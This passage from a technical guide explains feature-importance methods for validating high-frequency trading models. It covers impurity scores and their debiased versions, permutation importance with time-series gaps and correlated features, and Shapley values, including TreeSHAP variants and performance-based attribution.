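### Debiased versions

Recomputing the fall in impurity on data that the tree has not seen hardly helps, as Li and colleagues explain, because dividing a group can't increase its impurity on new data either. Their own version, MDI-oob, keeps the correction that each split made to the forecast in training, such as adding 0.2 basis points, and checks whether it agrees with the outcomes of observations that the random sampling left out of that tree ("out of bag"). For a split that fitted noise, agreements and disagreements tend to cancel.

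The scores were tested on 1,000 simulated observations with 50 features, five of them relevant, and on real genomic measurements with an artificial outcome. In both cases the noise had 100 times the variance of the signal. The figures below are the probability that a relevant feature ranks above an irrelevant one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Score | Simulated, deep trees | Simulated, shallow trees | Genomic, deep trees | Genomic, shallow trees |
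|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity importance | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Impurity recomputed on held-out data | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| MDI-oob | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

On the simulated data, MDI-oob improved the ranking from nearly reversed to only close to random, because removing a bias does not supply information that the sample lacks. In market data, ten-second imbalances measured one second apart share nine-tenths of their windows. An out-of-bag observation may therefore be nearly a copy of one in the training sample, so it is safer to test on data from a later day.

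*MDI+*, the method of Agarwal and colleagues, treats the tree's splits as inputs to a regression, adds the original features, shrinks the weights to limit overfitting, and scores each feature by how well its part of the regression predicts observations left out one at a time. In simulations where the signal explained between 10% and 80% of the variation, MDI+ often identified the relevant features more than 10% better than the next-best method, with the largest gains when the signal was weakest. Its rankings were also more stable. In a test on predicting the response to 24 cancer drugs, MDI+ had the fewest different genes in its top ten across 32 divisions of the data for 22 of the drugs. MDI-oob was much less stable because it measures importance on fewer observations. *Local MDI+* (2025) extends the approach to individual predictions.

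Other corrections address only the unequal numbers of possible cuts. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, offer a corrected score that takes little longer to compute than the original. Li and Melikechi add a tiny random number to every categorical feature before training, which gives it as many possible cuts as a continuous one. In their simulations with independent features and linear effects, this raised the probability that random forests ranked a relevant feature above an irrelevant one from 0.80 to 0.94. It did not improve XGBoost's rankings, so firms with boosted models have less reason to use it. Features also still receive credit for splits that fit noise, although that credit is spread more evenly.

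Debiased scores such as MDI-oob and MDI+ aim to find the features that really predict the outcome, which may differ from the features the firm's model relies on. MDI+ also fits a new model, separate from the one that sends orders. If the firm's model splits heavily on the random-number column, its forecasts depend on that column even though the column has no predictive value. A high training score with a held-out score near zero is therefore useful to a supervisor, because it suggests that an input moves the forecast without improving it.

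### The random-column benchmark

A firm can also directly measure how much importance noise receives by adding columns it knows are useless before training the model. It then treats any feature that scores no higher than these columns as indistinguishable from noise.

A continuous random column is too strict a benchmark for a yes/no flag, because it can be cut in more places. A shuffled copy of each real feature avoids this problem because it has the same values in a different order. Li and Melikechi added such copies to seven public data sets and ran a selection procedure meant to keep false discoveries to about 10%. On a data set of 1,000 German credit applicants with 20 features, the procedure selected an average of 6.7 of the 20 shuffled copies when it used impurity importance from a random forest, including all three continuous ones every time. It selected an average of 0.5 with XGBoost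 and none with the forest after the noise repair. The same test can be used on trading models, but these numbers will not carry over, because the signal in the credit data is much stronger than in price moves.

For a large model, the firm needs many random columns and a threshold near the top of their scores. If 1,000 features are all useless and of the same type, on average half of them will outscore a single random column by luck. Where forecasts overlap in time, such as one-second forecasts made every tenth of a second, a shuffled copy of a feature is also unrealistically jumpy. Taking the feature's values from a different day would preserve its smoothness while breaking its link with the price.

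### A fast first screen

Impurity importance can still help narrow down a long list of features. Milletich and colleagues ranked features by many methods, kept the top 5 to 100, and measured how well simple models predicted new data using only those features. On 22 classification data sets, the built-in scores of three boosting libraries ranked first, second and third among 17 methods. Permutation importance, which shuffles features and takes far longer, came 13th. The results were less clear on the eight data sets with a numerical outcome, as in price forecasting, where CatBoost came second of 18 but XGBoost came 12th. None of the comparisons used order-book data.

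The faults described above matter less when the scores are used to screen features than when they are used to explain a model. If A and B are near-duplicates, keeping one rather than the other changes the forecast little. A developer can use the scores to cut 1,000 features to 100 and then apply slower methods to those 100, as long as flags and other features with few values are checked separately. Neupane, Griva and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Explaining Unlawful Insider Trading*, decided against impurity scores for their final ranking because the scores are computed from training data and distorted by correlated features. They removed correlated features and ranked the others by SHAP on test data.

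The score is also a quick way to catch gross errors. A feature that leaked the future price move would probably rank at the top, and one whose data feed had frozen at a single value would score zero, because a tree cannot split on a constant.

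## Permutation importance and correlated market data

Impurity importance works only for trees, and it scores a feature higher for helping the trees fit noise. *Permutation importance*, also called mean decrease in accuracy (MDA), avoids both problems. A program shuffles one feature's values in data the model did not see in training, and measures how much worse the forecasts become. Leo Breiman introduced the idea for random forests in 2001, but it works for any model a firm can run, including a neural network.

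### The procedure

For feature A, the one-second imbalance, the steps are:

1. Choose a loss, which is a measure of how bad a forecast is. The usual choice for the size of a price move is the squared error.
2. Run the trained model on a period later than its training data, and record the average loss.
3. Put A's values from that period in random order, leaving the price moves and the other four features where they were.
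4. Run the same model on the altered data without retraining it. The rise in the average loss is A's score.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new random orders and average the results. Then restore A and move on to the next feature.

If the average squared error is 35.1 with the real values and 37.1 with the shuffled ones, A scores 2.

The choice of loss can change how features rank. A loss that counts wrong directions ignores the size of the move, so a feature that mainly helps with a few large moves may score well under squared error but close to zero under this loss. The scale also matters. *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (2022) divides the fall in accuracy by the original accuracy. On that scale, a feature whose shuffling lowers accuracy from 64% to 60% scores about 6%. But a coin toss is right 50% of the time, so shuffling the feature removes 4 of the model's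 14 percentage points above chance, or about 29%.

On held-out data, a column of random numbers should have a permutation importance of about zero, even if the model relies on it heavily. The numbers carry no information about the target, so shuffling them does not raise the error on average. To find an input that moves the forecasts without improving them, a validator can also record how far the forecasts change when that input is shuffled.

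### Gaps and blocks for time series

Held-out data are a fair test only if the training data do not contain the same outcomes. When a model forecasts the next second's move every tenth of a second, consecutive outcomes share nine-tenths of their window. López de Prado (2018), in *The Myth and Reality of Financial Machine Learning*, compares this to a laboratory where someone spills blood from each patient's tube into the next nine, so that the tubes can no longer be treated as independent samples.

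The simplest protection is to leave a gap between the training and test periods. If outcomes are measured over one second, a one-second gap keeps training outcomes from extending into the test period. Feature B averages over ten seconds, so a gap of more than eleven seconds also keeps its test values from overlapping with training outcomes. A firm with months of data can skip a whole day and lose only a small share of its data.

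In *Machine Learning for Asset Managers* (2020), López de Prado adapts permutation importance to finance by measuring how far a model's cross-validated accuracy falls when he shuffles single features or combinations of them. Cross-validation divides the data into, say, five consecutive blocks and tests the model on each block after training it on the other four, so most test blocks have training data on both sides. His textbook *Advances in Financial Machine Learning* therefore adds purging and an embargo. Purging removes every training observation whose outcome overlaps in time with one in the test block. The embargo also removes training data immediately after the test block, because events from the test period may still affect it. With 1,000 observations, a 5% embargo covers 50 of them.

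This procedure tests on all the data, which helps when data are scarce. But it averages results over five models, none of which the firm trades with, and four of the five have trained partly on data from after their test block. These problems matter little for López de Prado's purpose of finding the variables that belong in a theory of the market. A firm that has to explain one specific model should keep that model fixed and test it on later data.

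A block shuffle avoids the jumpiness of an ordinary shuffle by cutting the column into consecutive blocks and changing only their order. *Independence Testing for Temporal Data* (2019) gives the example of 100 observations split into 20 blocks of five. *infomeasure-rs* (2026), which describes a software library, recommends a block length that reflects how long the series stays correlated with its own past. B stays correlated with its own past for at least ten seconds, so one-minute blocks would be reasonable.

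If the model reads one row of features at a time, block shuffling gives nearly the same average score as ordinary shuffling, because each forecast depends only on its own row. Block shuffling matters more for judging whether the score could be luck. Features and forecast errors both tend to come in runs, and a few coinciding runs can produce a high score more often than an ordinary shuffle would suggest. *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020) finds that a related test, for whether a series is correlated with its own past, can have a false-alarm rate "shockingly different" from the intended one even in very large samples.

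Some neural networks take a sequence of past values as input instead of a single row of data. For these, *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models* (2021) shuffles a feature's values within a time window to test whether their order affects the model's output.

### Error ranges for weak signals

Man and Chan (2020), in *The best way to select features?*, used a random forest with 153 features to predict which of a strategy's trades would be profitable. Their data covered 464 trades from 2013 to 2019. With all the features, the forest correctly classified 53.8% of the trades from 2018 onwards.

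Suppose such a test contains 100 trades, and shuffling one feature changes the prediction for ten of them. If the feature is useless, about five changes turn a right prediction into a wrong one and five do the reverse, but the two counts typically differ by about three by chance. The useless feature therefore commonly scores 3 percentage points above or below zero, while the whole model beats a coin toss by less than 4 points.

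High-frequency firms have far more data, but they also spread the signal over many more features. In a linear model with uncorrelated features, a feature that explains 1% of the variation in price moves needs about 700 independent test observations before its expected score is two standard errors (the typical size of the error due to chance) above zero. A feature that explains 0.01% needs about 70,000, or three US trading days of non-overlapping one-second forecasts.

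Repeating the shuffle can't replace test data because it averages out the randomness of the shuffled order but not that of the test period. In the same linear setting, each source contributes about half the variance of a single-shuffle score, so even unlimited repeats would reduce the standard error by only about 30%. Five repeats, the default in scikit-learn, achieve most of that reduction.

Man and Chan increased the number of repeats from 1 to 1,000. The rankings became steadier, but in three of four data sets they never settled completely, probably because some features had almost equal scores. (Permutation importance was also less stable than LIME or SHAP, two other importance methods.)

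Madmoun's (2025) trading course, *Systematic Trading Strategies with Machine Learning Algorithms*, teaches students to report the standard deviation over repeated shuffles. That range doesn't account for chance variation between test periods. Scoring each test day separately gives a better range. If a feature's scores over 20 days average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.5/√20, or 0.11, and a range of two standard errors either side of the average is about 0.18 to 0.62. As with random columns, a long list of features needs a stricter threshold, because about 30 of 1,000 useless features would score more than two standard errors above zero by chance.

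### Substitution between near-duplicates

In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019), whom Zhou joined for the version published in 2021, prove a simple rule for linear regression. Standardise a feature so that its variance is 1, and let its weight in the model be *b*. If the model's errors are uncorrelated with the features, the expected score is

importance = 2*b*²

The real value and its random replacement are unrelated draws, each with a variance of 1, so their average squared difference is 2. The weight multiplies the difference by *b*, and so multiplies the squared difference by *b*².

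One model of the example share forecasts A + B, and another forecasts 2A. The correlation between A and B is 0.95.

| Forecast | Shuffle A | Shuffle B | Shuffle A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 2 | 2 | 7.8 |
| 2A | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The variance of A + B is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.95, or 3.9, and the joint score is twice that, or 7.8. This assumes that each A is moved along with its own B. If the program shuffles the two columns separately, the score is 5.9. The joint score is nearly twice the sum of the single scores because A and B usually move the forecast in the same direction, and shuffling one leaves the other's effect in place.

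The two models' forecasts have a correlation of about 0.99. If the A + B model explains 10% of the variation in price moves, the 2A model explains 9.7% on the same data. (Its errors then narrowly fail to meet the rule's condition, and A scores 7.8 rather than 8.) Yet the models have very different importance scores, and each set of scores correctly describes its own model.

Single scores also distort comparisons with features that have no duplicates. If the A + B model also included the price trend with a weight of 1.2, uncorrelated with both, the trend would score 2.9 and top the list, although the imbalance pair matters more. The problem grows with the size of the family. Forty versions of imbalance, each with a weight of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.95 with the others, would score 0.005 each when permuted separately but 7.6 when permuted together. A compliance officer who saw only the single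 scores could conclude that the model hardly uses imbalance.

### Market states that cannot occur

The 2*b*² rule applies to linear models. In more flexible models, shuffling has a second fault, which Hooker and Mentch call extrapolation. Shuffling one feature pairs its values with values of other features that never occur with them. In their example, a model includes both sex and pregnancy, and shuffling one of them produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

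The same happens with A and B. B's ten-second window includes A's one-second window, so if A is 0.9, B cannot be below −0.81, even if the other nine seconds showed only sellers. Shuffling can still pair an A of 0.9 with a B of −0.9. The model has no training data near that point, so its forecast there is an extrapolation, and the importance score partly reflects how the model extrapolates.

Hooker and Mentch simulated two features with a correlation of 0.9, only one of which affected the outcome, and trained random forests on 200 observations. The forests predicted well where there were data, but elsewhere each tree used the average of whichever distant observations its splits happened to group together. Forecasts there varied with the irrelevant feature, so it received credit. Neural networks trained on such data disagreed widely in the empty regions, which also inflated the importance scores.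 In a larger simulation, with ten features and 2,000 observations, both kinds of model ranked two correlated features above three others with the same true weight, and frequently above one whose weight was 20% higher.

Ordinary shuffling can greatly overstate a feature's importance. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a regression with products of pairs of features to Boston house prices. Shuffling a zoning feature raised the squared error by about 220, although the prices' total variance was only 84. When they restricted the shuffle to plausible combinations, the feature's score fell to 0.72 and other features ranked first. In a neural network, the ordinary score of one leading feature was about 300% higher than the restricted score, while a random forest's scores changed much less.

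The Dutch firms that the AFM surveyed multiply features together, such as trend and imbalance. If the product has its own column, shuffling only the trend column produces rows in which the product no longer equals trend times imbalance. The firm should recompute the product after each shuffle.

Some unusual combinations are worth testing. A spoofing order that lasts one second can raise A sharply while barely moving B. A validator worried about manipulation should construct that combination deliberately, because a random shuffle mixes it with combinations that no manipulator could create.

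### What the score converges to in a random forest

Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021) proved in *MDA for random forests* that the score approaches the sum of three terms as the amount of data grows, assuming that the forest learns the true relationship. The first is the explained variance that would be lost if the firm removed the feature and retrained the forest. The second is the variance that the feature would contribute if it were independent of the rest. The third has no clear interpretation, but it is zero for independent features and grows with the dependence between them.

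For A in the A + B model, the three terms are 0.10, 1 and 0.90, which add up to the score of 2 in the table. Only about 5% of A's score is information that B could not supply. As long as the features' effects add up, the total ranks them sensibly by their own contributions. Interactions between features can distort this ranking. In one of Bénard and colleagues' simulations, standard permutation scores ranked a pair of features with a correlation of 0.9 above a pair with a correlation of 0.6, although removing a feature from the second pair would have reduced accuracy more.

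The result also depends on the software. The scikit-learn library tests the whole forest on separate data, while the ranger package tests each tree on the observations left out of its training sample. Both scores approach the sum of all three terms. An option in randomForestSRC tests the forest on left-out observations, and its score approaches the sum of only the first and third terms, which would give A a score of 1. The randomForest package divides the score by its standard deviation, which can give a useless feature a high score. A report should therefore name the package and the setting.

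More test data does not solve the problem of correlation. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) shows that, in the linear case, the score of a useless feature correlated with useful ones does not shrink to zero as the test set grows.

### Conditional shuffling, retraining and clustering

Researchers have proposed three main remedies. Applied to the A + B model, they give very different numbers because they answer different questions.

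| Procedure | Score | Question | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffle | A: 2, B: 2 | How much worse is this model if A no longer matches the market? | Impossible market states |
| Conditional shuffle | A: 0.20, B: 0.20 | How much does this model gain from what A adds to the other features? | A separate model to predict each feature |
| Drop and retrain | A: 0.10, B: 0.10 | How much accuracy would the firm lose without A? | A new training run for each feature |
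| Cluster shuffle | A and B: 7.8 | How much does this model gain from imbalance as a whole? | No ranking within the group |

Madmoun warns that permutation importance underestimates correlated features, while Hooker and Mentch warn that it exaggerates them. Both warnings fit this example, because A's score of 2 is low compared with the pair's 7.8 but high compared with the 0.1 or 0.2 that A adds to B.

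*Conditional shuffling* changes only the part of A that the other features cannot predict. Suppose, in standardised units, B is 0.5 and A is 0.7. The program predicts an A of 0.475 from B, which leaves a remainder of 0.225. It then shuffles the remainders across moments and adds them back to the predictions, so A stays close to B. Some of the new values may still fall outside A's possible range. Borgonovo and colleagues prevent this by converting each feature to a normal distribution before the shuffle and back afterwards. In a simulation where the true importance scores were known, their scores were close to the true ones for linear models and neural networks but less accurate for forests.

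A firm with 1,000 features needs 1,000 good auxiliary models for this, and errors in those models carry over into the scores. The results are also easy to misread. If A and B both score near zero, each is replaceable, but the model may still depend almost entirely on imbalance.

*Dropping a feature and retraining* avoids impossible states. It shows whether a data feed is worth its price, or how much performance the model would lose without an input that others can manipulate. Retraining can also change the ranking of features substantially. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, Hooker and Mentch found that temperature looked important under ordinary shuffling but quite unimportant when they shuffled it and then retrained the forest. However, the retrained model did not send the orders, so this score cannot explain them.

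Retraining can be statistically noisy as well as slow. Bénard and colleagues simulated 200 features in five groups of 40, with a correlation of 0.8 within each group and one relevant feature per group. They counted how often each method ranked the five relevant features as its top five. A retraining method that repeatedly split the data never succeeded, and two standard permutation scores succeeded in 0% and 33% of trials. Their own method, *Sobol-MDA*, succeeded in 90%. It ignores the splits on a feature and recalculates the forecasts from the training data without growing new trees. It works only for random forests. The signal in this simulation also explained 90% of the variation, far more than in price data.

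*Clustering* groups near-duplicate features by correlation and shuffles all the columns of a group together. *SeqMaestro* (2026), from genomics, requires every pair in a group to have a rank correlation of at least 0.8 in absolute value and forms the groups without using the outcomes. A firm can also group features by meaning. *Deep Prediction of Investor Interest* (2019) shuffled six groups of features a hundred times to find out which kinds of information different investors' trading depends on.

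Adding or averaging the individual scores of a group's features is no substitute for shuffling those features together. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* reports the average impurity importance of the features in each economic category. Such an average falls when a developer adds near-duplicate features, even if the category matters just as much as before.

The main advantage of clustering is that the A + B and 2A models get almost the same group score (7.8 and 8), although their single scores differ sharply. But a group score does not show which of the two inputs the model uses, which matters if only one has a faulty data feed. Clustering also does not prevent impossible combinations between groups, such as an imbalance from a calm hour paired with the volatility of a crash.

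The published trading results for clustered importance are encouraging but weak. Chan (2021), whose company sells software for the method, describes tests in which he and Man used it to select features for random forests.

| Accuracy with | S&P 500 monthly returns | Trades of the Tail Reaper strategy |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 33.3% | 41.4% |
| Features chosen by ordinary shuffling | 51.7% | 52.9% |
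| Features chosen by cluster shuffling | 58.3% | 61.4% |

Chan gives no test sizes or error ranges. The percentages match 20, 31 and 35 correct forecasts out of 60 months, and 29, 37 and 43 out of 70 trades. If those were the test sizes, clustering added only four correct forecasts in the first case and six in the second, which could easily be luck. Tail Reaper's top two clusters kept their ranks across 100 random seeds, but this tests only the randomness in the program, not whether the ranking would hold in another period.

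## Shapley values for individual signals and whole models

Permutation importance scores a feature over a whole test period, so it cannot show why a model forecast a rise at a particular moment. *Shapley values* can help explain a single forecast by dividing it among the features. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley published the method in 1953 as a way to share a group's winnings among its members. In machine learning, the features are the members and the forecast is the winnings. SHAP is the software commonly used to calculate Shapley values.

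*Explainable AI Methods in Finance*, a set of conference slides (Bianchi, 2025), gives a typical example in which a model forecasts that a share will return 1.6% next month. The forecast starts from a *base value* of 0.2%. Momentum (the twelve-month price trend) adds 1.2%, low volatility adds 0.6%, and a high valuation subtracts 0.4%. Bianchi recommends SHAP for compliance and validation, and suggests telling the chief investment officer that the firm holds the share mainly for its momentum. That summary depends on several choices that a chart of the contributions does not show.

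### Averaging over every order

Suppose a model forecasts a rise of 0.8 basis points when the one-second imbalance is high and volatility is low, and no change otherwise. Each condition holds half the time, independently of the other, so the average forecast is 0.2 basis points. When both hold, the forecast is 0.6 basis points above the average, and Shapley values divide that difference between the two features.

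If A is revealed first, the expected forecast rises from 0.2 to 0.4, because volatility is low half the time. Learning that volatility is low then raises it to 0.8. A contributes 0.2 and volatility 0.4 in this order, and the contributions swap in the opposite order. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders, which here is 0.3 for both.

The general formula is

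φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature *i*, and *n* is the number of features.
- S is a set of features that are already known, not including *i*. The sum runs over every such set, including the empty one.
- |S| is the number of features in S, and the exclamation mark means a factorial, such as 3! = 3 × 2 × 1.
- v(S), the *value function*, is the expected forecast when only the features in S are known. S ∪ {i} is the same set with feature *i* added.

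The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. With two features, each of the two possible sets has a weight of one half.

Shapley proved that only this rule has all four of the following properties, as Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) recount in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*. The values sum to the forecast minus the base value (efficiency, or local accuracy). Two features that add the same amount to every set of other features receive the same value (symmetry). A feature that adds nothing to any set receives zero (the null-player property). If one model is the sum of two others, its Shapley values are the sums of theirs (linearity).

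Even with these properties, a signal's contribution is easy to misread as the amount the forecast would fall without it. In the example, A's share of the 0.8 forecast is 0.3, but without the high imbalance the forecast would have been zero, not 0.5. To find out whether the firm would still have bought, an investigator should change the input and run the model again.

### What replaces a missing feature

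The value function requires a forecast from only some of the features, but a trained model needs all of them. The software therefore has to fill in the rest, and Shapley's theorem gives no rule for doing so.

Suppose A and B both equal 1 in the model that forecasts 2A, where B is the ten-second imbalance. Both features have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.95. If only B is known, one option is to draw A from past data, ignoring B's value. A then averages 0, and so does the forecast. The other option is to infer A from B, which gives an expected A of 0.95 and a forecast of 1.9.

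| | Independent replacement | Replacement using the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected forecast, nothing known | 0 | 0 |
| Expected forecast, only A known | 2 | 2 |
| Expected forecast, only B known | 0 | 1.9 |
| Expected forecast, both known | 2 | 2 |
| **Shapley value of A** | **2** | **1.05** |
| **Shapley value of B** | **0** | **0.95** |

In the right-hand column, B adds 1.9 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. Its average is 0.95, which credits nearly half the forecast to a feature the model never uses. For the A + B model, both methods give each feature a value of 1. The independent values therefore distinguish the two models clearly, but the correlation-based values barely do.

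Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, describe independent replacement as true to the model and correlation-based replacement as true to the data. (Other papers call the first interventional or marginal, and the second observational or conditional.) They argue that the choice depends on the application, and give an example for each.

They support independent replacement with a model of loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to their averages, starting from the top. The predicted risk fell much further with the independent ranking. However, the test favours that method almost by construction, because in a logistic regression a feature's independent Shapley value is exactly the change in the model's score when the feature moves to its average.

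For the opposite case, they used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Their regression tended to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Correlation-based values spread the credit across the group, and ranking genes by these values recovered more of the 40. This is more useful to a biologist looking for genes to test, who has little interest in which ones a particular regression picked.

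A supervisor examining a trading algorithm usually cares about the particular model, because that model sends the orders. Independent replacement is better for finding out what drives the signal or whether others can manipulate it. If a spoofer could move B without moving A, the 2A model would not react, so a contribution of 0.95 from B would be a false alarm.

Correlation-based values are more useful for questions about forbidden information. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict mortality without body mass index, but the index received credit because it was correlated with features the model used. A firm that has removed a suspect data feed could use these values to check whether the remaining features substitute for it. Chen and colleagues add that ordinary correlation analysis can also find such substitutes.

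Like ordinary shuffling, independent replacement can create impossible market states, so the Shapley values of a flexible model partly reflect how it extrapolates. Inferring the missing values avoids this problem but requires a good estimate of how hundreds of features move together. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that Shapley-based explanations are unsuitable in general and advises using them only in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. Chen and colleagues consider each version meaningful in its proper context.

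*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third rule, which fills in the missing features with the values they would take if someone had deliberately set the known ones. This gives the same result as independent replacement when two features only share a common cause, and the same result as the correlation-based rule when each influences the other. A firm would therefore need to know how its features affect one another to use the method.

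For near-duplicates, grouping is simpler. If the firm treats A and B as a single imbalance feature in the 2A example, both replacement rules assign it the whole forecast of 2. Filom and colleagues mention grouping as a way to reconcile the two approaches. As with clustered permutation, the group value does not show which of the two inputs the model uses.

### Choosing the background period

Independent replacement draws the missing values from a *background sample* of past observations. The average forecast over that sample is the base value. In a linear model, the Shapley value of a feature is

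φᵢ = bᵢ × (xᵢ − μᵢ)

where bᵢ is its weight, xᵢ its current value and μᵢ its average in the background sample.

Suppose volatility has a weight of 0.5 and stands at 6 during a crash. Compared with an ordinary month, when it averaged 0, it contributes 3 basis points to the forecast. Compared with the rest of the crash day, when it averaged 5, it contributes 0.5 basis points. Both figures are correct for their background, the data used for comparison. A firm that chose the background after an incident could make volatility look like the main cause or a minor one, so it should fix the choice beforehand.

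*The Anatomy of Machine Learning-Based Portfolio Performance* (Goulet Coulombe, Rapach and colleagues, 2025) takes the background sample from each model's training window. This would suit a firm that refits its model daily, because the firm can store the sample with that day's version.

The sample also needs to be large and varied enough. According to Filom and colleagues, the SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 observations, and the typical squared error of the estimates is inversely proportional to the sample size. This relationship assumes that the observations are independent. A thousand consecutive seconds cover less than 17 minutes of trading, possibly all under similar market conditions, so a firm should sample across many days.

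### TreeSHAP

The forecasting model of Aït-Sahalia and colleagues has 117 features, which form more than 10³⁵ possible sets. For most models, software approximates the Shapley values from a random sample of orders or sets. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) describes a much faster method, now known as *TreeSHAP*, for tree ensembles.

The method relies on two of Shapley's properties. Linearity allows the program to explain each tree separately and add up the results. The null-player property means that a tree gives no credit to features it never splits on. Within a tree, the program does not repeat the calculation for every set. It passes through the branches once, keeping track of what proportion of the sets of each size would lead to each final group. The number of steps grows with

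trees × final groups per tree × depth²

For 100 trees that are each seven questions deep, the calculation takes about 630,000 steps, which a computer can handle easily. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that ordinary sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time to explain their kidney-disease data, which had 333 features.

An older shortcut, the Saabas method, credits each feature with the change in the forecast along the tree's path, which amounts to using a single order. In the opening example, it gives 0.2 to the feature at the top of the tree and 0.4 to the one below, although the forecast depends on both in the same way. TreeSHAP averages over all orders and gives each 0.3.

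The original version of TreeSHAP depends on the order of splits in a subtler way. When it reaches a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training observations that took it. This *path-dependent* version needs no background sample, but correlated features can distort its results.

Suppose high imbalance and low volatility still each occur half the time, but now occur together 40% of the time rather than 25%. The average forecast is then 0.32. Two trees can represent this model, one that splits on imbalance first and one that splits on volatility first, and they make the same forecast at every moment.

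| Method | Value of A | Value of volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, A at the top | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Path-dependent, volatility at the top | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Independent replacement, either tree | 0.24 | 0.24 |

In a similar example from Filom and colleagues, two trees compute the same function but differ in their most important feature. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) constructs two such trees in which a feature has a positive value in one and a negative value in the other. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) traces the problem to an implicit assumption that each splitting feature is independent of the rest.

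The other version of TreeSHAP, called *interventional*, uses a background sample and independent replacement. It gives the same answer for any two trees that make the same forecasts, but takes longer as the background sample grows. For CatBoost, whose symmetric trees each use few features, Filom and colleagues devised a fast method that uses the entire training set as the background.

TreeSHAP's default was the path-dependent version when Lundberg and colleagues wrote in 2019, but had changed to the interventional version by 2023. Because the choice of version can reverse a ranking, a validation report should specify the version, the software release and the background sample rather than just state that TreeSHAP was used.

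### From single forecasts to a global ranking

A feature's global importance is the average absolute size of its Shapley values over many forecasts. In a linear model with standardised, normally distributed features, a feature with weight *b* has a global importance of about 0.8 × |*b*| under independent replacement. Both features therefore score 0.8 in the A + B model, while in the 2A model A scores 1.6 and B scores 0.

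Near-duplicates still fill the chart with small bars. Forty versions of imbalance with weights of 0.05 would score 0.04 each, far below the 0.96 of a price trend with a weight of 1.2. The firm can fix this without rerunning the model by adding up the signed contributions of all forty versions for each forecast, then averaging the absolute values of these totals across forecasts. If the versions have correlations of 0.95 with each other, the imbalance family scores 1.56 and ranks above the trend.

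Adding the bars of the finished chart is riskier because they don't show the signs of the contributions. For example, a model that forecasts 5A − 5B responds to the difference between recent and older imbalance. Its two bars are 4.0 each, but the contributions mostly cancel, so their sum has an average size of about 1.3.

Averages also hide rare effects. A flag for a scheduled news release that adds 5 basis points to one forecast in 1,000 has about the same global score as a feature that shifts every forecast by 0.01 basis points. Lundberg and colleagues therefore plot a dot for every forecast. In their mortality data, covering 14,407 people, some medical tests with low global importance mattered greatly for a few people. To answer questions about unusual markets, a validator should look at the largest contributions as well as the average.

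### Dividing accuracy and profit

SHAP divides a forecast among the model's features, whether or not the forecast is accurate. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), which compares inflation forecasts, criticises the common practice of computing SHAP values on the training data, where a feature may look important because the model has fitted noise. It computes them on later observations instead. This is closer to how a firm uses a model, but features that fit noise still get credit, because a column of random numbers that the model gives weight to moves new forecasts as much as old ones.

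The alternative is to apply Shapley's formula to the forecasting error, which Borup, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues (2022) call the *performance-based Shapley value*. The value function is then the loss on new data when the model uses only the features in S. The contributions and a base value sum exactly to the model's total loss, and the method works for any model and any loss function.

Suppose price moves have a variance of 10 and equal A plus unpredictable noise, with A explaining 10% of that variance. A badly fitted model forecasts A + 0.5R, where R is the random column.

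| Feature | Average absolute SHAP | Permutation importance | Performance-based contribution to squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 2 | −1 |
| R | 0.4 | 0 | +0.25 |

SHAP correctly shows that R moves the forecasts, on average half as much as A does. R's permutation importance is zero, as expected for random numbers on held-out data. Only the performance-based value shows that R makes the forecasts worse. The squared error is 10 with no features and 9.25 with both, and would be 9 if the model ignored R.

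Borup and colleagues used the method on machine-learning forecasts of US inflation. They also proposed a *model accordance score*, which compares how predictors rank in the fitted models with how they rank by contribution to forecast accuracy. The first version of their study, *The Anatomy of Out-of-Sample Forecasting Accuracy*, reports important discrepancies between the two rankings and suggests causes that include overfitting and structural breaks, both familiar in trading. Because the application covers inflation, it gives little indication of how large the discrepancies would be in order-book models.

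Goulet Coulombe and colleagues extended Shapley values to portfolio performance. They trained boosted trees on 207 company characteristics to forecast monthly stock returns, then bought the stocks with the highest forecasts and sold short those with the lowest. From 1973 to 2021, this strategy had a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 1.80, compared with 0.47 for the market. Risk, earnings, momentum and seasonal momentum, four of their 20 groups of characteristics, accounted for 65% of the difference.

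The risk and momentum groups mostly helped performance until 2002 but often hurt it afterwards. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues also tried a simpler method that breaks the link between a group and the forecasts, and its results often differed substantially from the Shapley-based ones. Their Shapley-based method can include any rule that turns forecasts into positions, so a firm could in principle apply it to an algorithm's trading threshold as well as its model. But a contribution to profit does not explain why the algorithm placed a particular order. *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* (2023) notes that SHAP and Shapley performance attribution have little in common beyond using prediction models and Shapley values.

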